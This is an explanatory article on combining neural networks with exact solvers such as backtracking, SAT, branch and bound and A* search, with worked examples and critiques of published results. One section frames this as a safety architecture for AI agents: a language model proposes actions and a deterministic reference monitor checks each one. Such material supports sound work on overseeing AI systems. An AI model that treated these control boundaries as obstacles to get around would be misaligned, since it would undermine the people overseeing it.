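# Learned components inside exact algorithms as a safety architecture

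## What does it mean to put a learned component inside an exact algorithm?

Many programs that solve hard planning and scheduling problems can now use a neural network to guide the search for an answer, while ordinary code ensures that any answer obeys the rules of the problem. Researchers have begun to propose the same arrangement as a safety measure for AI systems that act on their own, with a language model suggesting actions and ordinary code determining which of them take place. In both settings, the *learned component* is the part whose behaviour comes from training, and it may be wrong on any input. The *exact scaffold* is the deterministic program around it, which controls what the component's output may affect.

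Sudoku is a small example. The player must fill in a partly completed 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A backtracking program picks an empty cell, writes in a digit that breaks no rule so far, and moves on to another cell. When it reaches a cell that no digit fits, it erases its latest entry and tries the next digit there. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that takes the starting grid and scores every digit for every cell, and the program tries the digits in the order of those scores. Good scores lead almost straight to the solution. Bad scores cause more backtracking, but the program still tries every digit the rules allow before it gives up, and it never accepts a grid that breaks a rule.

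### Exact solvers and what they guarantee

The backtracking program is *sound*, meaning that any grid it reports as a solution satisfies the rules. It is also *complete*, meaning that, given enough time, it finds a solution if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. This can take a very long time on hard problems, because the search may grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

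To use a solver, people usually translate their problem into a general format. One such format is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to its variables. Bertram and colleagues write a Sudoku this way with 729 variables, one for each combination of row, column and digit. A variable is true if that digit is in that cell. One clause of the formula requires the top left cell to hold at least one of the nine digits, and another forbids it to hold both a 3 and a 5. A 9×9 grid takes 11,988 such clauses, plus one for each digit given at the start. The whole formula can be made true exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

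Businesses more often want the best answer than any answer. A *mixed-integer program* (MIP) is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An example is choosing how many trucks to send from each depot at the lowest total cost. *Machine learning augmented branch and bound for mixed integer linear programming* (Scavuzzo, Aardal and colleagues, 2024) writes a MIP as minimising $c^T x$ subject to $Ax \geq b$, where $x$ lists the decisions, $c$ their costs, and $A$ and $b$ the constraints.

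The standard exact method for these problems is *branch and bound*. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves a much easier problem whose minimum cost is never higher than the original's. If the solution to the easier problem uses 2.6 trucks, the solver splits the original problem into two cases, at most 2 trucks and at least 3. This excludes no valid solution, since no whole number lies between 2 and 3. The solver then repeats the process on each case. The minimum cost of the easier version of a case is a lower bound on the cost of any solution in that case. If the solver has already found a complete solution that costs no more than this bound, it discards the case without exploring it further.

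At any moment the solver can also report an *optimality gap*, the proven distance between the best solution found and the best that could still exist. If the best solution found costs 104 and the lower bound is 100, the gap is 4/104, or about 3.8%. When the gap reaches zero, the solver has proved the solution optimal.

The mathematics does not determine many of the choices, such as which variable to split on or which case to explore next. A *heuristic* is a rule of thumb for making such choices, or a quick method for finding a decent solution, and it generally has no guarantee. An exception is an *admissible heuristic*, an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true cost, so a solver can safely use it to discard cases.

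An answer is easier to trust if it comes with a *certificate*, evidence that a simple independent program can check. A completed Sudoku grid is its own certificate, because anyone can check its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Certifying that a puzzle has no solution requires a proof that rules out every way of filling the grid.

Even then, the user has to rely on a *trusted base*, the code, specifications and assumptions that must be right for a guarantee to hold. A *specification* is the formal statement of what an output or action must satisfy. The trusted base is often larger than it looks. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write mathematical proofs and the proof checker Lean checks them with its kernel, a small core program. But the system also settles some steps by running compiled code, so part of the check depends on Lean's compiler being correct.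 The same paper notes that automated testing has found dozens of soundness bugs in solvers, most of them in z3, so a program can give wrong answers even if the algorithm it implements is exact.

### Two ways to keep a guarantee

Under *restricted choice*, the learned component only picks among options that all preserve the guarantee. The Sudoku network above works this way, since it decides which digit the search tries first and any order is safe. If the puzzles change and the network's choices get worse, the search slows down but its answers stay correct.

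Bengio, Lodi and Prouvost (2018), in *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave the general condition that an exact algorithm may use learning only where every possible decision is valid. It may therefore use learning to choose which fractional variable to split on, but not to discard cases based on a learned estimate. As a counter-example, they cited a program by Hottung and colleagues for rearranging stacked shipping containers, in which a network estimated the bounds. The estimates were not admissible, meaning they could be too high, so the program could discard the case that held the best solution.

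Under *output checking*, the learned component may produce anything, and an exact check accepts or rejects it. For example, a network can fill in a whole Sudoku grid at once, and a checker then rejects the grid if any row, column or box repeats a digit. The checker's specification must also require the grid to match the digits given at the start. Otherwise, a network could pass every time by returning the same valid grid for every puzzle.

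Checking alone preserves only soundness, because the system has nothing to return if the network never produces a valid grid. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) therefore adds a complete solver. The system returns the network's grid if it passes the check and otherwise runs the solver, so it never returns an invalid grid, however poor the network is.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

Kong and colleagues argue that even a network that solves nearly every puzzle needs a checker, and their main evidence comes from Sudoku. SATNet, a network built around a softened version of logical constraints, solves 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, the range in its training data. It solves only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits, although the rules are the same.

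The figures come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato et al., 2024), which compared SATNet with eight other networks. One of those, the Recurrent Transformer, solved every puzzle in the familiar range but only 30.3% of the sparser ones. The paper's own network, AKOrN, did best on the sparser puzzles, solving 89.5%, but it needed 4,096 attempts at each puzzle to do so.

Networks have improved since. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) lists accuracies of 55.0%, 87.4% and 98.75% for successive networks on Sudoku-Extreme, which has 422,786 hard test puzzles. The network with 98.75% accuracy still gets about 5,300 of them wrong. On a subset of 3,072 of these puzzles, *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) reports 99.65% accuracy when the model selects the answer from its own candidates and 99.95% when the answer is selected using a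 certificate.

Such results cast some doubt on Kong and colleagues' expectation that purely neural systems will keep breaking the rules on more than 1% of unfamiliar puzzles. They say a system that got below 1% in a benchmark registered in advance would refute them. Sudoku-Extreme is not that test, because it supplies its own training puzzles.

Their better argument, which holds however accurate networks become, is that accuracy describes a large set of answers, while a user usually has only one. If a network is right 99.9% of the time, a user with a single grid cannot tell from the network alone whether it is the one in a thousand that is wrong. The puzzle's difficulty is a poor guide, since the model in *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) solves some extremely hard puzzles and fails on some easier ones.

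The network's internal signals help somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones. Miyato and colleagues found that a quantity they call energy tends to be low when AKOrN's grid is correct, so Kong and colleagues overstate when they write that extra computation gives no means of making this distinction. But even when AKOrN picks the lowest-energy grid out of 4,096, it solves only 89.5% of puzzles. An exact check of the grid takes less than a microsecond and shows for certain whether it is correct.

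Kong and colleagues do not recommend exact checking everywhere. They give three conditions under which it pays:

- People can specify the constraints, and the constraints are hard ones that an answer either meets or breaks.
- Checking an answer is cheap compared with finding one.
- Violations are costly.

When people can write down only some of the constraints, one suggestion is to check those. A drug-discovery program could enforce the known rules of chemical bonding exactly and use a network to predict toxicity. This gives a much weaker guarantee, since an unsafe molecule can obey every bonding rule.

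Sudoku almost perfectly meets the conditions on specification and easy checking, but a network isn't needed to solve it quickly. According to the paper, the network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, while the exact solver Tdoku takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest ones. Sudoku is useful for controlled experiments because researchers can vary the number of given digits and hold everything else fixed. In practice, combining a network with an exact solver makes sense where exact search is slow, or where the network can do something the solver cannot, such as read a photograph or a sentence.

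### From solvers to agents

The survey by Bengio and colleagues gathered this line of work into a programme. Experts settle many of a solver's decisions by rules of thumb, either because the proper calculation takes too long or because nobody knows the best rule. A program could learn better rules from past problems, such as the records of a company that plans deliveries in Montreal every day. Lodi (2020), in *Machine Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, a lecture that shares the survey's title, listed preserving the guarantees of exact algorithms as a requirement. These guarantees are feasibility, meaning that the answer obeys the constraints, and sometimes optimality. Part of the field has kept to this requirement. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (Kimiaei, Kungurtsev and Olimba, 2025) covers only methods that still guarantee the global optimum.

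The newer proposal concerns AI *agents*, systems in which a model repeatedly chooses actions and sees their results. Most of these actions are *tool calls*, in which the model asks a program to do something, such as send an email or edit a file. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, treat the language model as an untrusted proposer. The model picks an action from a fixed list of types, and deterministic code with no language model in it decides whether policy allows the action. If it does, a trusted program carries out the action.

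In computer security, the deciding part has long been called a *reference monitor*. It checks every security-relevant action before it takes effect and can refuse it. The guarantee depends on *complete mediation*, which means that no action can take effect without passing the monitor. This is output checking applied to actions instead of grids. Bhattarai and Vu claim only that the monitor stops actions that the policy forbids. A user with permission to send emails, for example, can still send a harmful one.

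It is an open question which of a solver's guarantees still hold when a system acts in the world instead of in a search space. A backtracking Sudoku solver can erase a digit, but an agent can't reliably take back an email. Any completed grid that obeys the rules of Sudoku is correct, and no comparable set of rules exists for handling someone's mailbox well. Because an agent, unlike a Sudoku solver, may run indefinitely, its rules fall into two types. A *safety property* requires that something bad never happens, and a finite record of events is enough to show a violation. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite record can show a violation because the good thing could still happen later.

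The exact part's guarantee also applies only to the input it receives. In NeurASP, a system that Kong and colleagues use for comparison, a network reads the digits from images and an exact solver completes the puzzle. The solutions always obey the constraints for the digits as the network read them, but if the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver may return a valid solution to a different puzzle. Kang and Kim (2026) make the same distinction in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. A verifier can determine whether a proof is valid or whether a program returns the required output, regardless of what proposed it, but they call whether recorded data correctly represent the world "a question of another kind".

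## Which decisions can a solver hand to a neural network and stay exact?

A branch-and-bound solver makes thousands of decisions. Most affect only how long it takes to reach an answer, so a neural network can make them badly without making the answer wrong. A few determine which solutions the solver rules out, and one mistake there can lead it to report a false optimum.

### Branch and bound on a four-item problem

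Suppose a bag can carry 14 kilograms and there are four items to choose from. Item a weighs 5 kilograms and is worth 8, b weighs 7 and is worth 11, c weighs 4 and is worth 6, and d weighs 3 and is worth 4. With 1 for "packed" and 0 for "left out", the task is to maximise

$$8a + 11b + 6c + 4d \quad \text{subject to} \quad 5a + 7b + 4c + 3d \leq 14,$$

where every variable is 0 or 1.

The solver first allows fractions of items. The best packing then takes items with the highest value per kilogram first, which gives all of a, all of b and half of c, worth 22 in total. Because the aim is to maximise value, this relaxed value is an upper bound on what any packing of whole items can be worth.

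The fractional solution included half of c, so the solver splits on c. Without c, the best fractional packing is a, b and two-thirds of d, worth 21.67. With c, it is c, a and five-sevenths of b, worth 21.86. The solver continues with the second case because its bound is higher, and splits it on b. Without b, items a, c and d all fit, giving the first complete solution, worth 18. With b, the best fractional packing is b, c and three-fifths of a, worth 21.8, so the solver splits on a. Adding a would overload the bag. Without a, there is room for d, and b, c and d together weigh exactly 14 kilograms and are worth 21.

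The case without c is still open, with a bound of 21.67. All the values are whole numbers, so no packing in that case can be worth more than 21. The solver discards the case and reports 21 as the optimum. It has looked at seven cases, including the original problem.

Splitting on d first is a worse choice. The bounds are then 22 without d and 21.43 with it, and a solver that always continues with the highest bound looks at 13 cases before proving the optimum. If it first explores the case that includes d, it needs only nine. The answer is b, c and d every time.

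### Why the order cannot change the answer

Throughout the search, every valid solution to the original problem either lies in a case that is still open or is no better than the best solution found so far. This is true at the start because the whole problem is one open case.

Splitting keeps it true because the two new cases together contain every valid solution of the old one. An item is either in the bag or out of it. The solver closes a case for one of three reasons:

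- The relaxed version has no solution, so the case has none either.
- The bound shows that the case contains nothing better than the best solution found so far.
- The relaxed solution already consists of whole numbers, which makes it the best solution in that case. The solver keeps it if it beats the previous best.

None of these steps can lose a better solution, so when no open cases remain, the best solution found is optimal. *Evo-B&B* (2026), in which a language model guides the evolution of rules for choosing variables and cases, depends on this condition to certify its answers.

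The argument holds however the solver chooses a variable or a case, so any rule will do, including a random one, as long as the search finishes. With yes-or-no variables, each split settles one variable for good, so the bag problem produces at most 31 cases. The solver only has to limit the rule's choice to unsettled variables. If time runs out first, the best solution found and the bound are still correct, although the gap between them may be wide. All this assumes that the solver's own code is correct, an assumption that proof logging addresses.

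### What goes wrong when a network fixes a variable

Now suppose that a network trained on many similar bags predicts that a belongs in the best packing. This is a reasonable guess, since a has the highest value per kilogram and the relaxed solution includes all of it. If the solver accepts the guess as fact, it has 9 kilograms left and can add either b, for a total value of 19, or c and d, for a total of 18. It proves that 19 is optimal and reports a gap of zero.

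The proof holds only for the problem with item a already packed, not for the original problem, whose optimum is 21. The solver's output gives no sign of the error because the search never covered packings without a.

The packing of a and b is valid, but the claim that nothing better exists is false. If the solver had kept the original problem's bound of 22, it could have reported 19 with a gap of 3/22, or about 13.6%, and then searched the packings without a. The same prediction is harmless when the solver uses it only to find a good solution early.

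### Sorting the decisions

The same test applies to a solver's other decisions. A decision is safe to learn if every option leaves the statement about open cases true.

| Decision | What a bad choice can do | Can a network make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which variable to split on | Create more cases | Yes |
| Which open case to explore next | Delay good solutions | Yes |
| Which value to try first | Delay good solutions | Yes, if the solver returns to the other value |
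| Which valid cuts to add | Slow the solver down | Yes |
| Whether to discard a case | Lose the best solution | Only if a proven bound confirms it |
| What value to fix a variable at | Lose the best solution | Only if the solver later searches the other values |
| What a new cut should be | Lose the best solution | Only with a proof that the cut is valid |

A *cut* is an extra inequality that removes fractional solutions without removing any whole-number ones. Items a, b and c together weigh 16 kilograms, so no valid packing contains all three, and the solver may add $a + b + c \leq 2$. This lowers the first bound in the example from 22 to 21.67. Solvers can generate many cuts, but Scavuzzo and colleagues note that adding too many slows the calculations and makes them numerically unstable. A network can help by choosing which cuts to add, and this is safe because every candidate cut is valid.

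Kimiaei and colleagues survey only exact methods, so they place learning mainly in choosing variables, cuts, the order of cases and the solver's settings.

### Learning which variable to split on

Much of the research has focused on the choice of variable, the first row of the table, because it has a large effect on speed. For each candidate variable, a classical rule called *strong branching* solves the relaxed versions of the two cases that a split would create. It then picks the candidate that improves the bound most. This produces small searches, but with 100 candidates a single decision requires solving 200 linear programs. Many researchers have therefore trained networks to imitate strong branching with a fraction of the computation.

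*Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (Strang, Alès and colleagues, 2026) describes PlanB&B, a system trained without an expert to imitate. It adapts MuZero, a reinforcement-learning system that plans ahead inside a learned model of its environment. The first of PlanB&B's three networks turns the current case into an internal description. The second predicts the descriptions of the two cases that splitting on a given variable would produce. The third estimates which variable to split on next, how large the remaining search will be, and whether a case will need splitting. During training, PlanB&B looks ahead through these predicted cases to find better splits and learns to choose them directly.

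PlanB&B uses one of those estimates to predict which cases the solver will close, and drops them from its simulated search. If the solver dropped real cases based on the same prediction, it could lose the optimum. But the surrounding solver, the open-source program SCIP, solves the actual relaxation of each case before closing it, so errors in PlanB&B's model of the search, however large, at worst create extra work.

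Strang and colleagues tested it on four types of problem, using 100 new problems of the training size and 100 larger ones for each. The table gives average solving times in seconds, excluding preprocessing. "Imitation" is a network trained to copy strong branching.

| Problem type | SCIP's own rule | Imitation | PlanB&B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 2.27 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Combinatorial auctions | 1.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
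| Maximum independent set | 2.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Multiple knapsack | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Set covering, larger | 48.4 | 23.1 | 46.2 |
| Combinatorial auctions, larger | 14.8 | 9.4 | 9.1 |
| Maximum independent set, larger | 90.0 | 38.6 | 41.1 |
| Multiple knapsack, larger | 22.1 | 43.5 | 51.2 |

At the training size, PlanB&B beat imitation on all four problem types and SCIP's rule on three. On the larger problems, imitation was faster than PlanB&B on three types. On multiple knapsack, SCIP's rule took about half as long as imitation and less than half as long as PlanB&B. Strang and colleagues attribute much of this to depth-first search, which PlanB&B's training method relies on and which takes longer to find the best solution as problems grow.

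These times come from the trained network alone, without planning, because planning during a solve also takes time. On the independent-set problems, PlanB&B was also tested with planning before each split. On the larger ones, planning cut the number of cases by up to about half, and with nine planning steps per decision, the solving time matched imitation's.

A language model can also write the branching rule. In *LLM4Branch* (2026), the model writes it as a short program, and a separate procedure then tunes the program's numerical settings using the solver's measured performance. The correctness argument covers such a program as long as it can only choose the variable to branch on and cannot change the solver's bounds or its list of open cases.

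### Learning what to leave out

Yilmaz and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *A Study of Learning Search Approximation in Mixed Integer Branch and Bound*, added a learned policy to SCIP in an exact and an approximate form. After each split, the network selects the left case, the right case or both. They trained it on data from SCIP runs, with labels showing which cases led to one of the ten best solutions. In the exact form, the solver explores the selected case first and the other later. In the approximate form, it discards the case the network did not select.

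On set covering problems, the network's recommendation matched the label 76.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for always giving the most common label. In the exact form, the network's mistakes only make the solver slower. The fastest exact version took 35.7 seconds on average to find the optimum and prove it, compared with 26.4 seconds for SCIP's default rule. Under a short time limit, the approximate form's solutions were on average about a sixth as far from the optimum as the default rule's, but it doesn't prove that they are optimal. An earlier system by He and colleagues (2014) also learned when to discard cases, and *Learning to Branch* (2018) points out that this system may occasionally discard a case that contains the optimum.

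Fixing variables is a more drastic step, since each yes-or-no variable the network fixes halves the number of combinations left to search. *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (Nair, Bartunov and colleagues, 2020) introduced a well-known version called Neural Diving. A network predicts values for the whole-number variables and selects which of them to fix. The solver SCIP then solves the much smaller problem that remains. The system can repeat this with up to 100 different sets of fixed variables and keep the best result.

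Any solution Neural Diving finds is valid, because the smaller problems keep all the original constraints. On collections of similar problems, it came within 1% of the best known value, on average, three to ten times faster than a tuned version of SCIP. But Nair and colleagues report that it sometimes misses the optimum and every solution close to it. Given enough time, SCIP overtook it on electricity-grid problems and on MIPLIB, a standard collection of varied test problems.

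They therefore combined Neural Diving with Neural Branching, a network that chooses which variable to split on. Neural Diving supplies good solutions, and branch and bound on the original problem supplies the bound. In the bag example, diving would find the packing worth 19, and branch and bound would give the limit of 22. The gap between the two is correct even though the network's guess about a was wrong.

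### Does Apollo-MILP preserve optimality?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Apollo-MILP*, try to make fixing more reliable by checking the network's predictions against a solver. They describe the result as reducing the problem while "preserving optimality". The method repeats three steps:

1. A network predicts values for some of the variables.
2. A solver looks for the best solution that differs from the prediction in no more than a set number of those variables.
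3. Apollo fixes the variables on which the prediction and the solver's solution agree.

Liu and colleagues prove that values on which the prediction and the solver agree are at least as likely to be right as values from either one alone, assuming that a value is more likely to be right when the two agree on it. They also prove that if the search in step 2 has a valid solution, the reduced problem has one too. Neither result shows that the reduced problem still contains an optimal solution.

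The bag example shows how it can fail to. Suppose the network predicts that a is in and c is out, and the solver may change one of these. The best packing within reach is a and b, worth 19. It agrees with the prediction on both variables, so Apollo fixes both. This rules out the packing worth 21, which requires changing both a and c. Liu and colleagues motivate their rule with two students who give the same answer to a multiple-choice question, which makes the answer more likely to be right. In Apollo, though, the solver starts from the network's prediction and may change only part of it.

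The experiments do not settle the matter either. On two of the four problem types, the paper reports a gap of zero to the best known solutions, but only because Apollo's own results served as those solutions after beating what the commercial solver Gurobi had found in an hour. On the other two types, Apollo's results were slightly worse than the best known, with an average objective value of 123.05 on set covering against 122.95. Every run hit its limit of 1,000 seconds, so the shortfall could come from wrongly fixed variables or from lack of time.

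The results are good evidence that Apollo finds good solutions quickly. Combined with Gurobi, it beat Gurobi alone on all four types in the same time. However, it is meant to find optimal solutions but does not guarantee them.

### Learning to write new cuts

Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Evolution of Symbolic Acceleration Inequality Families for MILP*, have language models write inequalities for whole classes of problems, such as delivery routing or job scheduling. They accept an inequality if it passes three tests, without proving that it is valid: its code must run, it must not exclude the stored solutions of a few small problems (two by default), and it must remove at least one stored fractional solution. They then select among the accepted inequalities by how far each narrows the solver's gap.

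An invalid inequality can pass such tests. In the bag example, $b + c \leq 1$ removes the first fractional solution, in which b and c add up to 1.5. It would also pass on any bag whose best packing leaves out b or c. Here the best packing contains both, so the inequality excludes it and the solver would report 19.

Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge the missing proof, and they later ran a larger check. They ran the solver without the new inequalities for up to 48 hours on each test problem, and it proved an optimum for 287 of them. The inequalities excluded none of these optima. This is encouraging, but even if the 287 problems were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. The check covered only nine problems in one class, and the solver proved no optimum for any of the 165 problems in a routing class.

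The missing proof also makes the speed results harder to interpret. On job scheduling, the new inequalities narrowed the solver's reported gap by 62.1% on average. But the solver calculates that gap with the new inequalities in place, so an inequality that wrongly excluded good solutions could also narrow it.

### A* search and estimates that never exceed the true cost

Finding a lowest-cost route or plan raises the same question. The standard exact method, *A\* search*, keeps a list of places it has reached but not yet explored. For each place $n$, it adds the cost of getting there, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the remaining cost, $h(n)$. It explores the place with the lowest total, $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$, next and stops when that place is the destination.

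Suppose there are two routes to a city. One takes 4 hours to reach town A and another 6 from there, and the other takes 5 hours to reach town B and another 7 from there. If the estimated remaining times are 5 hours from A and 6 from B, the estimated totals are 9 and 11 hours. A\* explores A first and finds the 10-hour route. It can then stop, because the route through B must take at least 11 hours.

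If a network instead estimates 9 remaining hours from A, the total for A rises to 13. A\* explores B, finds the 12-hour route and stops, since 12 is less than 13. It never explores A, so it reports the slower route as the fastest.

If the heuristic is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, A\* cannot return a route that costs more than the cheapest one. Until A\* has reached the destination by a cheapest route, its list of places to explore contains some place on that route. That place's total, the cost so far plus the heuristic's estimate, is at most the cost of the cheapest route, so A\* will explore it before accepting anything more expensive.

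A user who can accept a slightly worse route can give the network more freedom. *Weighted A\** multiplies an admissible estimate by a factor $w$ of at least 1 and explores the place with the lowest $g(n) + w\,h(n)$ first. A place waiting to be explored on the cheapest route scores at most $w$ times the cheapest cost, so the search never accepts a route that costs more than that.

*Focal search* keeps the same limit but lets a network choose. It uses an admissible heuristic to find the lowest total in the list, $f_{\min}$, and then allows any rule to choose among the places whose total is at most $w f_{\min}$. This second rule, as *Revisiting Bounded-Suboptimal Safe Interval Path Planning* (2020) notes, need not be admissible, and *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (2021) gives the job to a learned policy. Since $f_{\min}$ never exceeds the optimal cost $C^*$, the cost $C$ of the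 route it returns satisfies

$$C \leq w f_{\min} \leq w C^*.$$

With $w = 1.25$ in the example, $f_{\min}$ starts at 9 and the limit at 11.25, so the network may explore B first. But the 12-hour route it finds there is over the limit, so the search must explore A before it can return anything, and there it finds the 10-hour route.

The version of focal search in *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (2025) returns $f_{\min}$ with the solution, so the user can see how close to optimal the solution must be. This may be closer than $w$ guarantees. A network can delay the proof that a solution is close enough to optimal by repeatedly passing over the place that keeps $f_{\min}$ low. *Probabilistic Focal Search* (2026) therefore sometimes ignores the guiding rule and explores the place with the lowest total. On sliding-tile puzzles and travelling-salesman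 problems, this could cut the number of places explored by about 90% or more.

### A language model that proves its own estimates

Focal search needs an admissible heuristic from somewhere else. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the heuristic itself and a proof that it is admissible. The system solves planning problems, which ask for the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches a goal. These problems are grouped into domains, such as lifts that carry passengers between floors. Testing cannot show that a heuristic is admissible for a whole domain, because it must be admissible in every situation in every problem, including problems far larger than any tested.

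The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes both the heuristic and the proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language as well as a proof checker, so the proof concerns the same program that the planner runs. It has to establish two properties:

$$h(s) = 0 \text{ at every goal}, \qquad h(s) \leq c(a) + h(s') \text{ for every action } a \text{ leading from } s \text{ to } s',$$

where $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. The second property means that no action can lower the estimate by more than the action costs. Along any plan, the estimate has to fall to zero by the end, so it cannot have been higher than the plan's total cost at the start. The heuristic is therefore admissible.

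For lifts, the model's heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor the lift still has to visit. If the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5, the estimate is four. The lift must move to floor 3, let the passenger board, move to floor 5 and let the passenger leave.

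An automated controller then rejects any file from the model that adds axioms or uses Lean commands that skip a proof or accept unverified code. It also rejects weak heuristics, since an estimate of zero everywhere is admissible but useless. To pass, a heuristic must solve at least as many training problems as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and explore fewer situations in total on the problems both solve.

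Some heuristics are admissible only under assumptions about the domain, for example that no two blocks sit directly on the same block. The model writes these assumptions as checks, and LeanPlan does not use the heuristic on a problem that fails them. Three of the 1,170 test problems failed their checks. The checks also exposed a mistake in a set of competition problems, where a floor tile was listed as empty although a robot was standing on it.

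LeanPlan obtained a heuristic with a valid proof for each of the 13 domains in the study, taking an average of 70 minutes and costing an average of $17.30 per domain. With five minutes per problem, it solved 348 test problems and Scorpion solved 272, though Scorpion did better in five of the domains. The largest difference was on competition problems with more objects than any training problem in their domain, where LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

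The proofs cover only the plans LeanPlan returns, so if it finds no plan, the user has no proof that none exists. Pereira and colleagues note that the proofs also assume the correctness of Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the program that reads in the problem, and the definitions that express the planning language in Lean. The optimality guarantee applies to the problem as described, so if the description leaves out something about the real lift, an optimal plan can still be unsafe to carry out.

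## What is lost when the network guides the search badly?

When a network only decides the order of a search, bad guidance leaves the answer correct, but the solver can take far longer to reach it. Completeness sets no limit on that time. A program that tests every setting of 60 yes-or-no variables is complete, but at a billion settings per second it needs more than 36 years to go through them all.

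### Running out of time

The result a user has at a deadline depends on the type of problem. In the bag example, the solver can prove the optimum within seven cases if it splits on item c first, but not if it splits on d first. A user who stops the c-first search after five cases has a packing worth 18 and a proof that no packing is worth more than 21.8, a gap of 17.4%. After three cases, the user has an upper bound but no packing.

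A SAT solver has no such halfway result. It returns an assignment, reports that none exists, or gives no answer. The main contest for these programs allows 5,000 seconds per problem and counts an unsolved problem as 10,000 seconds (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*). The SAT Competition listed the answer as unknown for 62 of the 400 problems in its 2025 contest. The 2026 winner solved 276 problems within the limit, according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). Optimisation contests also penalise a missing proof. Under the MiniZinc (2026) scoring rules, a solver that finds the best answer without proving it optimal loses to one that also proves it.

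Learned guidance has changed these counts very little so far. In *SAT-ACT*, Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to make choices for CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. They produced the training data by pausing the solver, trying several choices from that point and comparing the resulting searches. On one family of artificial problems, the network cut the number of dead ends by 42%. Out of 400 contest problems each year, the number on which CaDiCaL ran out of time stayed at 149 for 2023, fell from 136 to 134 for 2024 and fell from 147 to 144 for 2025 when the network was added.

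The guided version gained slightly overall because each year it proved more problems unsolvable than CaDiCaL alone did, but it found solutions to one or two fewer. So on some problems CaDiCaL alone finds a solution in time and the guided solver, which is just as complete, does not.

### One network, three solvers

Bertram and colleagues used G-RRM, the Sudoku system described earlier, to test when guidance saves time. Their network alone solves 91.1% of 1,000 standard 9×9 test puzzles. They used its output to guide three exact solvers: a backtracking program written in Python and the SAT solvers Glucose and CaDiCaL.

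Both SAT solvers give a variable a value, work out what follows and continue until they reach a contradiction, called a *conflict*. They then learn a new clause that rules out the combination of values responsible. From time to time they restart the search but keep most of what they have learned. G-RRM sets the value they try first for each variable. In each cell, this is true for the digit that the network scores highest and false for the other eight.

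The table gives the median speedup on 9×9 puzzles. A value below 1 means that the guided solver was slower.

| Solver | All puzzles | Network's grid correct | Network's grid wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 33.3 | 30.1 | 0.98 (not significant) |
| Glucose | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.00 (not significant) |
| CaDiCaL | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) |

The backtracking program gains most because it spends nearly all its time on search. CaDiCaL spends most of its time on internal bookkeeping, so even perfect hints don't speed it up significantly. Its average time rose from 4.3 to 4.8 milliseconds because loading the hints takes time.

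The guided backtracking program's median time fell by a factor of 33.3, but its average time fell by a factor of only 7.7, because the network gives wrong hints on 8.9% of puzzles and those puzzles take up about nine-tenths of the program's total time. Guidance therefore helped least on puzzles that were already harder. Without it, the program's median time was 42 milliseconds on the puzzles the network got wrong and 18 milliseconds on those it got right.

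The largest number of dead ends on any puzzle also rose, from 192,185 to 555,689. On 16×16 grids, where the network gets only 22% of puzzles right, guidance cut Glucose's median number of conflicts from 93 to 43.5 but raised the 95th percentile from 284 to 396.

These times exclude the time taken to run the network. Guidance reduced Glucose's median time from 0.35 to 0.21 milliseconds, so a network that takes more than about 0.14 milliseconds per puzzle makes solving slower overall than it would be without guidance.

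### Should a solver be able to ignore its hints?

Bertram and colleagues argue that guidance works best in a solver that can override it. CaDiCaL keeps trying the hinted values after every restart unless a learned clause forbids them, so wrong hints given with high confidence can keep sending it back to the same part of the search space. Glucose may replace the hints with its own choices when it restarts, which lets it leave that part sooner.

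The mechanism is plausible, but the comparison between the two solvers is weak evidence for it. On puzzles with wrong hints, neither solver's speed changed significantly. CaDiCaL's overhead is a simpler explanation for why it did not gain from correct hints.

An experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative, because it uses one solver, CP-SAT, and changes only how it treats the hints. One version drops the hints after 10 conflicts, while another allows up to 100 conflicts as it tries to repair the hinted grid. On 16×16 puzzles, CP-SAT took an average of 24 milliseconds without hints, 31 when it dropped the bad hints early and 97 when it tried to repair them. Even dropping them early was slower than using no hints at every grid size.

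A solver that is free to ignore bad hints can also discard good ones. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) trained networks to suggest the order in which a solver should pick variables. On random problems with up to 200 variables, this sometimes cut the work by more than half. On problems from the 2024 SAT Competition, it made no significant difference. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that on long runs the solver's own rules soon overwrite the suggested order, which would limit the benefit of a good network as well as the harm from a bad one.

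### When the network can delete options

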